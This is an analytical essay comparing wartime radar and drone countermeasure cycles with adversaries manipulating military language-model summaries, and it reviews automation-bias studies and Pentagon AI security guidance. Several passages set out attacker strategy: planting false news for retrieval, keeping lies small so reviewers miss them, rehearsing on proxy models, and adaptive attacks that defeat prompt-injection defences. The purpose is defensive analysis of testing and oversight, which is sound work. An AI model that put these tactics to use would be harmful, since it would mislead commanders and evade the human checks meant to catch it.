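The race to adapt during the RAF's night bombing of Germany is unusually well documented because the RAF counted its losses after every raid. Squadron Leader Rob O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* traces that race from one invention to the next. He argues that electronic warfare was the most important factor in the campaign, so his explanations need more caution than his figures. Weather, for example, also changed the losses a great deal from night to night.

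In March 1942 the RAF began large-scale use of Gee, a system of radio pulses from Britain that navigators used to find their position. In July the Germans formed a unit to jam it, and by August, about five months after its introduction, they had impaired it over occupied Europe. Crews could still use it to fly in a concentrated stream.

The best-known case is Window, strips of foil that bombers dropped to create false echoes on German radar. On 25 July 1943, 746 bombers released 92 million strips on the way to Hamburg, producing the echoes of some 11,000 aircraft. The RAF lost 1.5 per cent of the force, compared with 7.2 per cent on a raid there in similar weather a year earlier. Losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent on three more raids within ten days, and to 7 per cent on 17 August, when the RAF attacked the V-weapons site at Peenemünde. According to RAF studies, continued losses at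 that rate would make a force ineffective. The comparison is rough because the Peenemünde figure comes from a single night and a different target, but the Germans had recovered much of their effectiveness in little more than three weeks.

German controllers changed their tactics before their radar was repaired. They stopped guiding each fighter to a particular bomber and broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole stream, which the cloud of foil, known as Window, helped to reveal. The pilots flew into the stream and looked for bombers by eye. Most night fighters didn't have an airborne radar on frequencies unaffected by Window until early 1944, about six months after the Hamburg raids. A military that uses language models would also be able to change its procedures as well as its technology. A headquarters can tell its staff immediately to stop relying on web pages, even if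 a better model is months away.

By late August the British were also jamming the commentary with engine noise, and German speakers in England later broadcast false orders to the fighters. The Germans resorted to a forces radio station, on which waltzes meant Munich and jazz meant Berlin, until the British jammed that too.

Oboe, a more accurate bombing aid, lasted much longer. The aircraft that carried it flew very high, and for about a year German attempts to jam it had little success. In January 1944 the Germans shot one down and recovered the equipment. Within a week they were jamming the signal, and the hit rate fell from 90 per cent to under 25. But the British had expected this and immediately switched to new versions on other wavelengths. They kept the old signal running as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months. In the model's terms, the captured equipment cut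 W to a few days, but F was close to zero because the British had prepared the fix in advance.

The RAF did much worse at noticing. Its bombers carried a radar called H2S that showed crews the ground below, and most crews found it so useful that they left it on for the whole flight. From November 1943, some German fighters carried receivers that could detect H2S from up to 60 miles away. Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent that month to 6.3 per cent in January. The new German airborne radar also contributed, and O'Dell writes that the RAF was oblivious to both. H2S showed no sign of a fault because it was working as designed. Staff could be just as satisfied with a summarising tool while an enemy was using it against them.

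### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Adaptation in Ukraine is faster, and the figures are less reliable. The usual example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. The Japan Times (2024), citing confidential Ukrainian studies, reports that the shells worked well at first and then lost effect as the Russians adapted their jamming. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), given to Congress, reports that their success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent after six weeks. The Ukrainian figures in Kyiv Post show a slower decline, from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. According to the Sun Journal, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The decline was real, but it is unclear whether it took six weeks or seven months.

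Radios in Ukraine also need reprogramming or replacing after about three months, according to Patt's written testimony, but Defense One (2024) quoted him the same month as saying three weeks.

More recent estimates also vary. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) puts the lag between Ukrainian innovations and Russian changes at three to six months. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted in an article from the think tank CEPA, put the cycle of new drones and new defences at between two weeks and three months. Molloy describes innovation cycles of weeks in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things, since a workshop can build a response in weeks but an army may need months to distribute it.

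The contest over radio frequencies shows each step of the cycle. Molloy reports that the small drones pilots steer through video goggles used two main bands in 2023, and frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who runs his brigade's electronic warfare (the news site has no connection with the Pravda network). After a drone that his unit couldn't jam hit them, they examined its chip, which could work at anything from 300 to 1,100 megahertz. They concluded that the Russians could switch to any frequency in that range with a software update, so they ordered jammers in advance for frequencies that nobody was using yet.

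Then both sides began flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Ukraine responded with interceptors, cheap drones that hunt other drones. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the Russians adapted very quickly. They studied new Ukrainian equipment in videos posted on social media, flew their drones higher, painted them to be harder to spot and learned to dodge. By May 2026 Russia was also fitting jammers to its long-range attack drones to disrupt interceptors, Ukrainian officials said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses*. Russia has also turned to jet engines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. One expert quoted there thinks a delay of several dozen seconds could make it impossible to intercept a target moving at 500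 to 700 kilometres an hour.

Developing a countermeasure is often faster than deploying it. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, deputy director of a Ukrainian company that makes jammers, told Ukrainska Pravda that the problem was the "institutional speed of deployment" rather than a lack of technology. He has a commercial interest in faster deployment, but soldiers described similar problems. Few units keep detailed records of their jamming equipment, and command hasn't told them clearly how to report what they learn. Khrapchynskyi also knew of crews who had hidden antennas inside metal boxes, which stops them working. Another manufacturer estimated that covering the whole 1,300-kilometre front with its system would take 6,000 jammers, and it had raised a tenth of the money.

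Patt offers the best evidence that it matters where the programmers are. He said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 per cent efficiency, while units that relied on companies struggled to reach 20 per cent. Units with programmers may be better in other ways too, so faster reprogramming may not explain the whole gap.

The closest Ukrainian example to military AI dates from 2022. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how Russian camouflage confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new pictures to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model, and the drones had a software patch within days. West and colleagues want the Australian forces to be able to do this routinely in 24 to 72 hours. A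 unit that finds a fault usually can't change the software without triggering several stages of certification. West and colleagues also worry that nobody checks the quality of improvised patches and that different units can end up with different versions.

If an adversary takes 30 days to find a workaround (W) and noticing it takes another 20 (D), a three-day fix would keep a tool working 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a ten-day fix. Keeping the ten-day fix but noticing in 10 days would do slightly better than the three-day fix, at 60 per cent. Once fixes are fairly quick, the remaining gains come mainly from noticing workarounds sooner and making them harder to find.

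Supporters of rapid adoption can point to Ukraine's sea drones. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War* (2026), credits Ukraine with quickly fielding imperfect but usable boats and learning from combat instead of test sites. This worked partly because failure was easy to see. The operator of a sea drone watches through its camera, and the pilot of a jammed aerial drone loses the signal. In both cases D, the time taken to notice the failure, may be a few seconds. A false summary gives no such warning, so the Ukrainian figures are a much better guide to how fast an enemy can adapt than to how fast a headquarters would realise it had been misled.

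A fix is easier to spread to a language model on a shared platform than to a jammer, because it doesn't require building thousands of new devices. But a supplier can withdraw a shared service overnight. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network, and the Institute for the Study of War reported that this was already harming Russia's long-range targeting while Russia looked for substitutes. Any force that relies on one commercial model faces a similar risk.

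### Why passing a fixed test says little

West and colleagues also describe a training exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system. Some somersaulted, some hid under cardboard boxes and some walked in single file. The system's training data contained nothing like this, so it didn't recognise them as people. West and colleagues argue that if engineers had retrained the model overnight, the Marines would not have had the same success on later days. Retraining would probably have defeated the somersaults and boxes, but the Marines could also have used the night to come up with new tricks.

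In a fixed test, testers run a list of known attacks against a tool and report the share it blocks. This is useful for catching recurring faults and for comparing two products at a given time. It has two defects as a forecast of what an enemy will achieve. Developers can train the tool on the same attacks, or on close copies, so a high score may not show that it can block different ones. The list also stays fixed, so the test doesn't capture how an enemy drops attacks that fail and varies those that nearly worked.

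Suppose each new variation of an attack has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. The tool would then score about 99 per cent in a test of 100 attacks, but an enemy that keeps trying has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. An enemy that learns from each failure would need fewer attempts. A program can generate 300 variations of a paragraph in minutes, so the main limit on the enemy is whether it can see which ones worked.

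*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass language models' defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules). Researchers had already studied adaptive attacks on defences for image classifiers. In RAND's work with radar reflectors, retraining restored the software's score against the kind of reflectors it had just been shown, but that doesn't show how it would do against a Red team that adapted by redesigning them.

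An attacker in a study can usually make as many attempts as the study's budget allows. An enemy that gets no feedback from a closed military network is more like an attacker limited to a fixed list of attacks, unless it can practise on a public version of the model or a captured computer. Tests that use a fixed list are therefore most misleading for tools that an enemy can buy or steal.

A better test would give a red team the tool, a deadline and permission to keep adjusting, and then report how much effort a reliable workaround took. A result such as "three people needed eleven days" is a rough estimate of W, since an enemy may have more people or worse access. The estimate also helps show when extra testing is worth the delay. With W at 30 days, D at 20 and F at 10, the tool works half the time. If testers add 20 days to F, they have to raise W above 50 days for the tool to work more than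 half the time. The delay may well be worthwhile if the red team finds faults that an enemy would otherwise have found in a month, but if it finds nothing that engineers can repair, the delay only keeps the old version in use for longer.

### Using a capability or holding it back

Window also shows the harm that can come from saving a good method for later. By 1942 both Britain and Germany knew that foil strips could blind radar, but neither used them. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each feared that the other would copy the idea. In the last months of 1942, while Britain held Window back, the RAF was losing 4.5 per cent of its bombers per raid. It is hard to say how many of those crews Window would have saved, since the Germans would also have started adapting sooner.

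O'Dell reports that Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was so alarmed by German trials of the strips in 1942 that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures. The British kept their strips in store while they modified their own radars to resist them, and Churchill then authorised their use. Britain used the delay to prepare a defence, but Göring wasted it by trying to keep the secret from his own engineers. A military that depends on language models and knows how to mislead them can similarly keep the method secret while it repairs its own systems.

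A defender can also hold systems in reserve, as the British did with the later versions of Oboe. A headquarters might keep a second detector or a second model out of daily use so that an enemy cannot practise against it. But its own staff can't practise with it either, and faults that half a million users would have found in a week remain when the reserve goes into action. Testing the reserve against a red team on a closed network would reveal some of them.

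A method of attacking a language model is harder to stockpile than radar chaff because model updates can break it. If the target's owner updates the model every month and each update has a one in ten chance of breaking the method, the method has a 28 per cent chance of still working after a year. The attacker can test it on the public version, which alerts the developer if the developer is monitoring use, or on a minor military target, which may reveal the method before the battle it was meant for. Frequent updates therefore push an enemy to use its methods early, when less may be at stake.

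The enemy also has to notice when its method stops working. If a defender deletes a planted document, its author may see that it no longer has any effect and start work on another. The defender can instead quietly exclude the document from the summaries and leave everything else unchanged, much as the British kept the old Oboe signal on the air. The enemy then keeps writing documents that have no effect. To maintain the deception, the headquarters would sometimes have to act as if it believed the false report that the ferry was broken, and accept that the lorries got across.

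## Whether human operators notice manipulated output

At the ferry crossing, the analyst who corrects the draft before 6 a.m. is best placed to notice a misleading summary. Officials point to people like her when they defend military AI. Emil Michael, for example, said that specialists still develop the target lists. On this view, a deceived model can do little damage because a competent person reviews its output before anyone acts on it.

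To do that job, the analyst needs time to check the draft and information that hasn't passed through the model, such as the drone pictures. She also needs to know the crossing well enough to find a sudden drop in traffic odd, and to have the authority to hold back a paragraph that her commander is waiting for. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how Britain's Post Office believed its faulty accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters who knew they had stolen nothing.

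Time may be the hardest of these to protect. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement can become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

In the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to study an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then suggested an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

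People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

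*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The error counts cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including the ones where the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

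Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so this would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The figure probably includes rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't show West Point's training caused it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which other research has found to reduce over-reliance. An analyst who starts with the model's draft doesn't have that protection.

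Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Such trust is sensible when the only danger is ordinary error, but an enemy who has found a workaround since the tests benefits from the trust they created.

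The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't mention it. At the ferry crossing, the missing report of heavy traffic would cause this kind of error.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that can identify a target and fire without human input while a person supervises. In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services taught people to use them.

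The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its rote drills taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a human reviewer confirmed the mistaken target. Real threats were also rare. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

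Breaking Defense reported that two of the 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, the second after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The Navy favoured human decisions and had several qualified sailors identify each contact. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita take this as evidence that teaching people to be sceptical of a machine also carries risks. But one of their main sources for the Navy's scepticism is a 1991 training manual, which doesn't show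 what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues instead that both disasters happened because the military developed and bought its software badly. He also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a patch but saw no urgency, because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. If Ding is right, more sceptical operators would not have fixed the underlying fault. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, applies similar reasoning to adversaries and argues that designers largely determine the conditions for human oversight before a system reaches its users. For example, an analyst can't check a summary against the drone pictures if the software doesn't let her see them.

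### Soldiers who ignored the AI

Two more recent experiments found soldiers less deferential than the Patriot crews. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested a replica of a real targeting system's interface on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

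Reluctance to use AI is different from the ability to tell when it is wrong. A soldier who distrusts every recommendation will reject good ones as well as bad ones. In the experiment, giving participants more detailed information also removed the gap between the human and AI sources. That is welcome if the details are true, but details planted by an enemy might persuade people in the same way. The experiment did not set out to test this.

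In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had correct AI-style labels on people and objects, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

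The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw in the videos, so wrong labels didn't mislead them and correct labels didn't help them. In one set of videos, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may explain part of the result. A modest effect could also easily go undetected in a sample of 81.

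### Why a sentence is harder to check than a label

The Australian cadets could compare each label with the object beside it. To check the sentence "traffic at the crossing has fallen, probably because the ferry is out of service", an analyst has to look for evidence of the trend and of the cause in different places.

Fluent writing can also make people less inclined to check a model's output. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that a language model's advice seems more credible when it comes with fluent explanations. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

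The US Army War College found in experiments with Army staff officers that language models were unreliable at calculation and geographic reasoning, according to Military Strategy Magazine. An officer with a map and a calculator has a fair chance of catching such mistakes. A planted story is harder to catch because the model may be accurately summarising a real document, in which case checking the citation will only confirm that the document says what the model claims.

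The closest test of a steered language model comes from data analysis. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Herdağdelen and colleagues gave expert analysts AI agents with randomly assigned preferences about choices such as which population to study and how to weight the data. The analysts followed those preferences in 86 per cent of choices. Such choices often have several defensible answers, so the analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes, and they might have made some of the same choices alone. But an adversary could change a conclusion by steering several defensible choices in the same direction, leaving no single error for a reviewer to find.

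An adversary also has good reason to keep its lies small. Suppose thirty lorries use the crossing each night. If the adversary makes the summary report none, and the analyst notices nine times in ten, the lie hides three lorries on average. If the summary reports twenty, and she notices three times in ten, the lie hides seven on average. The smaller lie is also less likely to expose the adversary's method. A large lie makes sense mainly when the adversary needs to deceive the headquarters only once.

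An adversary can choose which errors to cause, so studies of accidental errors can't settle how people would cope with manipulation. In the aircraft experiments, the AI was wrong at random. The harder rounds entirely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants couldn't verify the advice, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sensibly left those rounds out when they counted errors. An enemy would concentrate on cases like those. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore best read as a rate for errors that people can check, and the rate for errors an enemy has chosen could be much higher.

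### Training, sources and a second channel

The most direct remedy, which none of these experiments tested, is to train people with deliberately false outputs, as PLA Daily has recommended for Chinese commanders. A review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin provides some indirect support. It found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional false summaries in training might similarly reduce these errors by making a reliable tool seem less dependable.

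A short course might be worse than none if it moves people from ignorance to overconfidence. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to worry about this, although it compares different people rather than following the same people through a course. Training also goes out of date when the tool changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggest that organisations may need to requalify users after upgrades, which would be hard for a platform with half a million regular users and frequent new models.

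Too much suspicion is also a problem. Suppose an enemy has manipulated one summary in a thousand, and trained staff flag 80 per cent of the manipulated summaries and 5 per cent of the rest. They would raise about sixty false alarms for every manipulated summary they caught. Busy staff might soon stop investigating, much as people stop using an automated aid that gives too many false alarms.

The evidence for showing operators the sources behind an output is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Those studies didn't test citations in an intelligence summary, but they suggest that links should make checking easy by opening the exact passage, with its date and origin. Even good links show only the sources the model used, so they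 won't reveal a genuine report that it left out.

A second, independent channel could reveal the missing report. For the Australian cadets, that channel was the video, which probably helped them resist the wrong labels, but the researchers didn't test what would happen without it. The channel has to be independent of both the model and its sources, which rules out a second language model that searches the same web pages.

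An easier measure is to have the analyst write down her own estimate before she reads the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The estimate helps only if she bases it on the raw reports, and reading those every morning would remove much of the reason for having the tool.

A headquarters could do this for a random sample instead. Suppose it picks one daily summary in 20 and asks a second analyst to write her own from the pictures and intercepts without seeing the draft. If every summary is misleading and she always spots the difference, the headquarters would take 20 days on average to notice the problem. Checking one in 5 would cut that to 5 days. If she spots the difference only half the time, both figures double.

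## How the Pentagon assesses the risk before and after deployment

Having a second analyst rewrite one summary in twenty checks a tool that staff already rely on. The Pentagon also examines systems before letting them run on its networks. In August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared, it set up Task Force Lima to work out what generative AI would require.

### Task Force Lima

The group's founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed it to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor uses of the technology across the department. Its five objectives were to speed up promising projects; connect scattered research; work out what the technology would mean for training, staffing and policy; teach responsible use; and coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners,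 industry and universities. The memorandum mentions "significant new risks" and calls for protection measures, but none of the objectives concerns an enemy who attacks the models.

The task force soon produced interim guidance for users. The Pentagon didn't publish it, but a spokesperson described it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*. The task force asked each part of the department to write down the risks of each use, decide which to accept and why, and plan how to reduce the rest, rather than banning the tools. Staff could put only publicly releasable material into public chatbots and were to cross-check the output. Navy Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, who led the task force, said that people everywhere were still learning how easily someone could reverse-engineer a model or extract information by questioning it. His concern about extraction was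 sensible at a time when the main danger was staff pasting documents into ChatGPT.

CDAO's three-page *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, released in December 2024, is the public account of what the task force learned. It lists security vulnerabilities, limited test methods, invented answers and a lack of explainability as problems that restrict where the department can use generative AI. It doesn't specify the vulnerabilities or use the words "adversary", "poisoning" or "prompt injection", though the full report may cover these topics.

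Its most striking finding is that the security concerns around generative AI change too fast for the department's older rules for authorising systems to keep up. In the American debate, people who want faster adoption could cite this as proof that the approval process is obsolete, while people who want more testing could cite it to argue that approval under those rules doesn't mean much.

The task force advised the department to keep piloting language models. It recommended provisional authorisations for them on the main commercial clouds, and test teams embedded in the pilots so that testing could begin with the first users instead of waiting for a finished product. It also recommended that the department learn more about the tools in experimental settings before deploying them to everyone. It then recommended its own closure and divided its work among permanent offices. The digital and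 AI office would keep looking for better test methods in coordination with the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost most of its civilian posts five months later.

GenAI.mil opened to the whole workforce a year after that summary. No public document shows whether anyone embedded test teams in the pilots that preceded it.

### The 2025 security guide

The Department of Defense's main public instructions for securing AI are in its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The chief information officer's staff wrote the first version in July 2024 and the second a year later. The guide applies to any AI system the department uses or operates, including those contractors run on its behalf, so it covers both recognition systems and chatbots.

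Much of the guide is optional. It describes itself as tailoring guidance and best practice, and each organisation chooses which of the suggested protections are appropriate and feasible and sets its own tolerance for risk. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although it says their owners should use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade. It also cites binding rules, under which every system needs a current authorisation before it can run and its owners have to monitor it afterwards.

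For its list of threats, the guide relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. ATLAS collects attacks observed in the real world and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security researchers. A new method enters the catalogue only after somebody reports it, and an enemy saving a method for a war will try to prevent that.

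The guide sorts threats by stage of a system's life and lists controls for each stage. Controls are the standard security measures that federal agencies choose from. One of these controls is penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would.

| Stage | Threats listed | Examples | Suggests penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | 1 | Compromised hardware, data or models from a supplier | No |
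| Development | 4 | Model poisoning, unauthorised access | Yes |
| Deployment and use | 23 | Evasion, injection attacks, model extraction | No |
| Monitoring | 3 | Evasion, floods of misleading data | No |

The guide's table lists no penetration testing for the stage with by far the most threats. An organisation can add it, and elsewhere the guide recommends repeated testing and says that testing in a realistic contested environment is needed to confirm that supply-chain protections work. But a team that follows the table would use mock attackers during development and rely on scans and monitoring once the tool is in use, which is when an enemy first gets a chance to study the tool's effects.

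The mapping from threats to controls is also imprecise. All 23 deployment threats share a single paragraph of advice about configuration, identity checks, encryption, contingency plans, scanning and monitoring, so an assessor can't learn from it which measure would stop which attack. Encryption, for instance, makes a model harder to steal but doesn't protect it from a false news story it reads on an open website.

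Three months before the second version, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at MITRE published a more detailed scheme, *SAFE-AI*. It matches individual ATLAS threats to controls for four parts of a system: its environment, its software platform, the model and the data. It also describes the risk that remains once the controls are in place and includes interview questions for assessors. They wrote it because assessors trained on ordinary software may miss threats specific to AI. NIST, whose catalogue of controls the whole government uses, had not yet revised it for AI.

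The guide's list of threats may also be out of date. It seems to come largely from 2024, since the revision notes mention minor edits and new controls for models but no new threats. The guide lists "injection attacks", a term security staff have long used for malicious commands sent to databases, and never mentions prompt injection or AI agents. A busy reader working from a checklist might overlook both, though a well-informed one would think of them. The guide does call its tables a starting point and tells readers to consult ATLAS itself.

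### One chatbot, from category to monitoring

Suppose the staff of the division at the ferry crossing want approval for the tool that drafts the morning summary. The guide's steps might apply to them as follows.

Pentagon staff begin by categorising the system according to how much harm would follow if someone stole its information, altered it or made it unavailable. Because a commander moves troops based on the system's summary, the staff should rate the harm from altered information as high. That rating measures how bad a deception would be, but not how often an enemy might try one or how quickly the enemy would recover from a failed attempt.

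The rating also doesn't fit false news well. In federal security rules, protecting integrity mainly means preventing improper changes to information. The local website's story about the broken ferry was false when it was published, and the tool retrieved it unchanged, so nobody tampered with it. The guide does warn that poorly protected input data can lead models to "misinformed choices", so a team could treat planted stories as an integrity problem, but the team would have to make that connection itself.

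Next the staff choose controls. The category determines a standard set, and the guide suggests additions such as validating input, filtering output and watching accounts for unusual use. The staff can depart from the standard set if they record the reasons in a security plan. If the tool exchanges data with another system, the owners need a written agreement about the connection. That would work for the allied unit's reports, but the division can't sign an agreement with every website in the region.

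The threat list used at this step does include an adapting adversary. Two of its 23 entries are training a proxy model, which stands in for the real one, and verifying an attack before using it. The enemy at the crossing would use these techniques to practise on a public chatbot. The guide therefore covers attackers who rehearse, but it doesn't address how long a defence should hold out against them.

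In testing, scanners check the software for known flaws. Engineers fix those flaws and rerun the model to check that the fixes haven't harmed it. Scanners find only flaws that others have already reported, so they will usually miss a model's tendency to accept a rumour repeated five times. A person plays the enemy only if the staff order a penetration test, and the instructions determine whether that person plants false articles or only tries to break into the server. The guide sets no minimum time for such a test and doesn't specify whether testers should adjust their attack after it fails.

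The results then go to the authorizing official, who grants the authority to operate (ATO) and is responsible for the risk. If testers found a serious flaw that engineers can't fix in time, the official can refuse approval, or allow deployment with a written justification and a plan for dealing with the flaw. The guide sets no general standard for how much evidence is enough.

The ATO covers the computers and software that host a language model, while the model itself needs only a security assessment, which the team adds to the file. Adding a new model to an approved system therefore doesn't usually require a new authorisation, though the official can insist on one. Under the January 2026 strategy, new models should arrive within 30 days of release, so one approval could cover many of them in succession. The guide still calls for an assessment of each model and fresh scans whenever one arrives,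 so the safeguard depends on the quality of those assessments.

The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decision. This division of labour is reasonable for most software, since a security official needn't judge whether a payroll program is any good. It creates a gap with the summary tool, because a model that repeats the story about the ferry has performed badly without anyone breaking into a system. Security staff may consider this an accuracy problem while accuracy testers consider it a hostile act, so it's possible that neither group will deal with it. For performance, the guide refers readers to the AI office's responsible AI toolkit.

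The guide treats monitoring as vital once the tool is in use, and its advice on monitoring comes closest to addressing the counter-adaptation problem. It advises staff to look for behaviour that departs from what the model learned, floods of misleading "chaff" data, and hostile queries designed to make monitoring expensive. At the crossing, though, the model behaves normally, reading a few plausible articles and summarising them well, so there may be no departure to detect.

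An authorizing official can also accept the risk of not monitoring at all, with a documented justification. This exception can be legitimate, such as when a computer in the field has no connection to send logs. But the guide leaves it to others to set standards for how often to check performance, and the only fixed schedule it gives is for reviewing security controls, at least once a year. If only that yearly review could catch the planted stories, and the enemy started at a random point in the year, the division would rely on misleading summaries for six months on average.

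CDAO's *Risk Management*, a web page for teams adopting AI, asks whether they have a plan for security incidents specific to AI and whether they run regular stress tests. The teams' answers are not public.

### A crowd of clinicians tests three chatbots

The best-documented public red-teaming exercise on the Pentagon's use of language models took place in military medicine. The Pentagon's digital and AI office ran it through a crowdsourced testing programme and announced the results in January 2025. The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it. According to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the department tested three popular language models for summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot.

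Participants found over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025), an average of about four each. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts they made, how serious the problems were or how many people reported the same one. It also combines biased answers with security flaws, which have different causes and remedies. The announcement didn't name the models either.

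The participants were the people who would use such tools, so they were well suited to noticing errors such as a summary that omits an allergy. They weren't trained to think like a foreign intelligence service, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they planted false records for the model to read. The exercise is therefore good evidence that ordinary experts can find many faults quickly and at fairly low cost, but much weaker evidence about deliberate attack.

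*DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* (Fox) reports that officials hoped to produce sets of test questions they could reuse on other products. A small team could then check each new model in hours. Recruiting a new crowd of testers every few months would cost more, but it would give a better idea than a fixed set of questions of what people can find when they adapt.

The same method would suit intelligence work. Two hundred analysts could each spend an afternoon trying to get a summarising tool to accept a false report, using a closed copy of the system. The Pentagon hasn't said that it has done this.

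### GARD and the search for general defences

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, was studying how AI can be deceived before chatbots became popular. DARPA's *GARD* describes a programme that started from the observation that defences for machine learning tended to work only against the particular attack they were built for. The programme sought defences that would withstand whole categories of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

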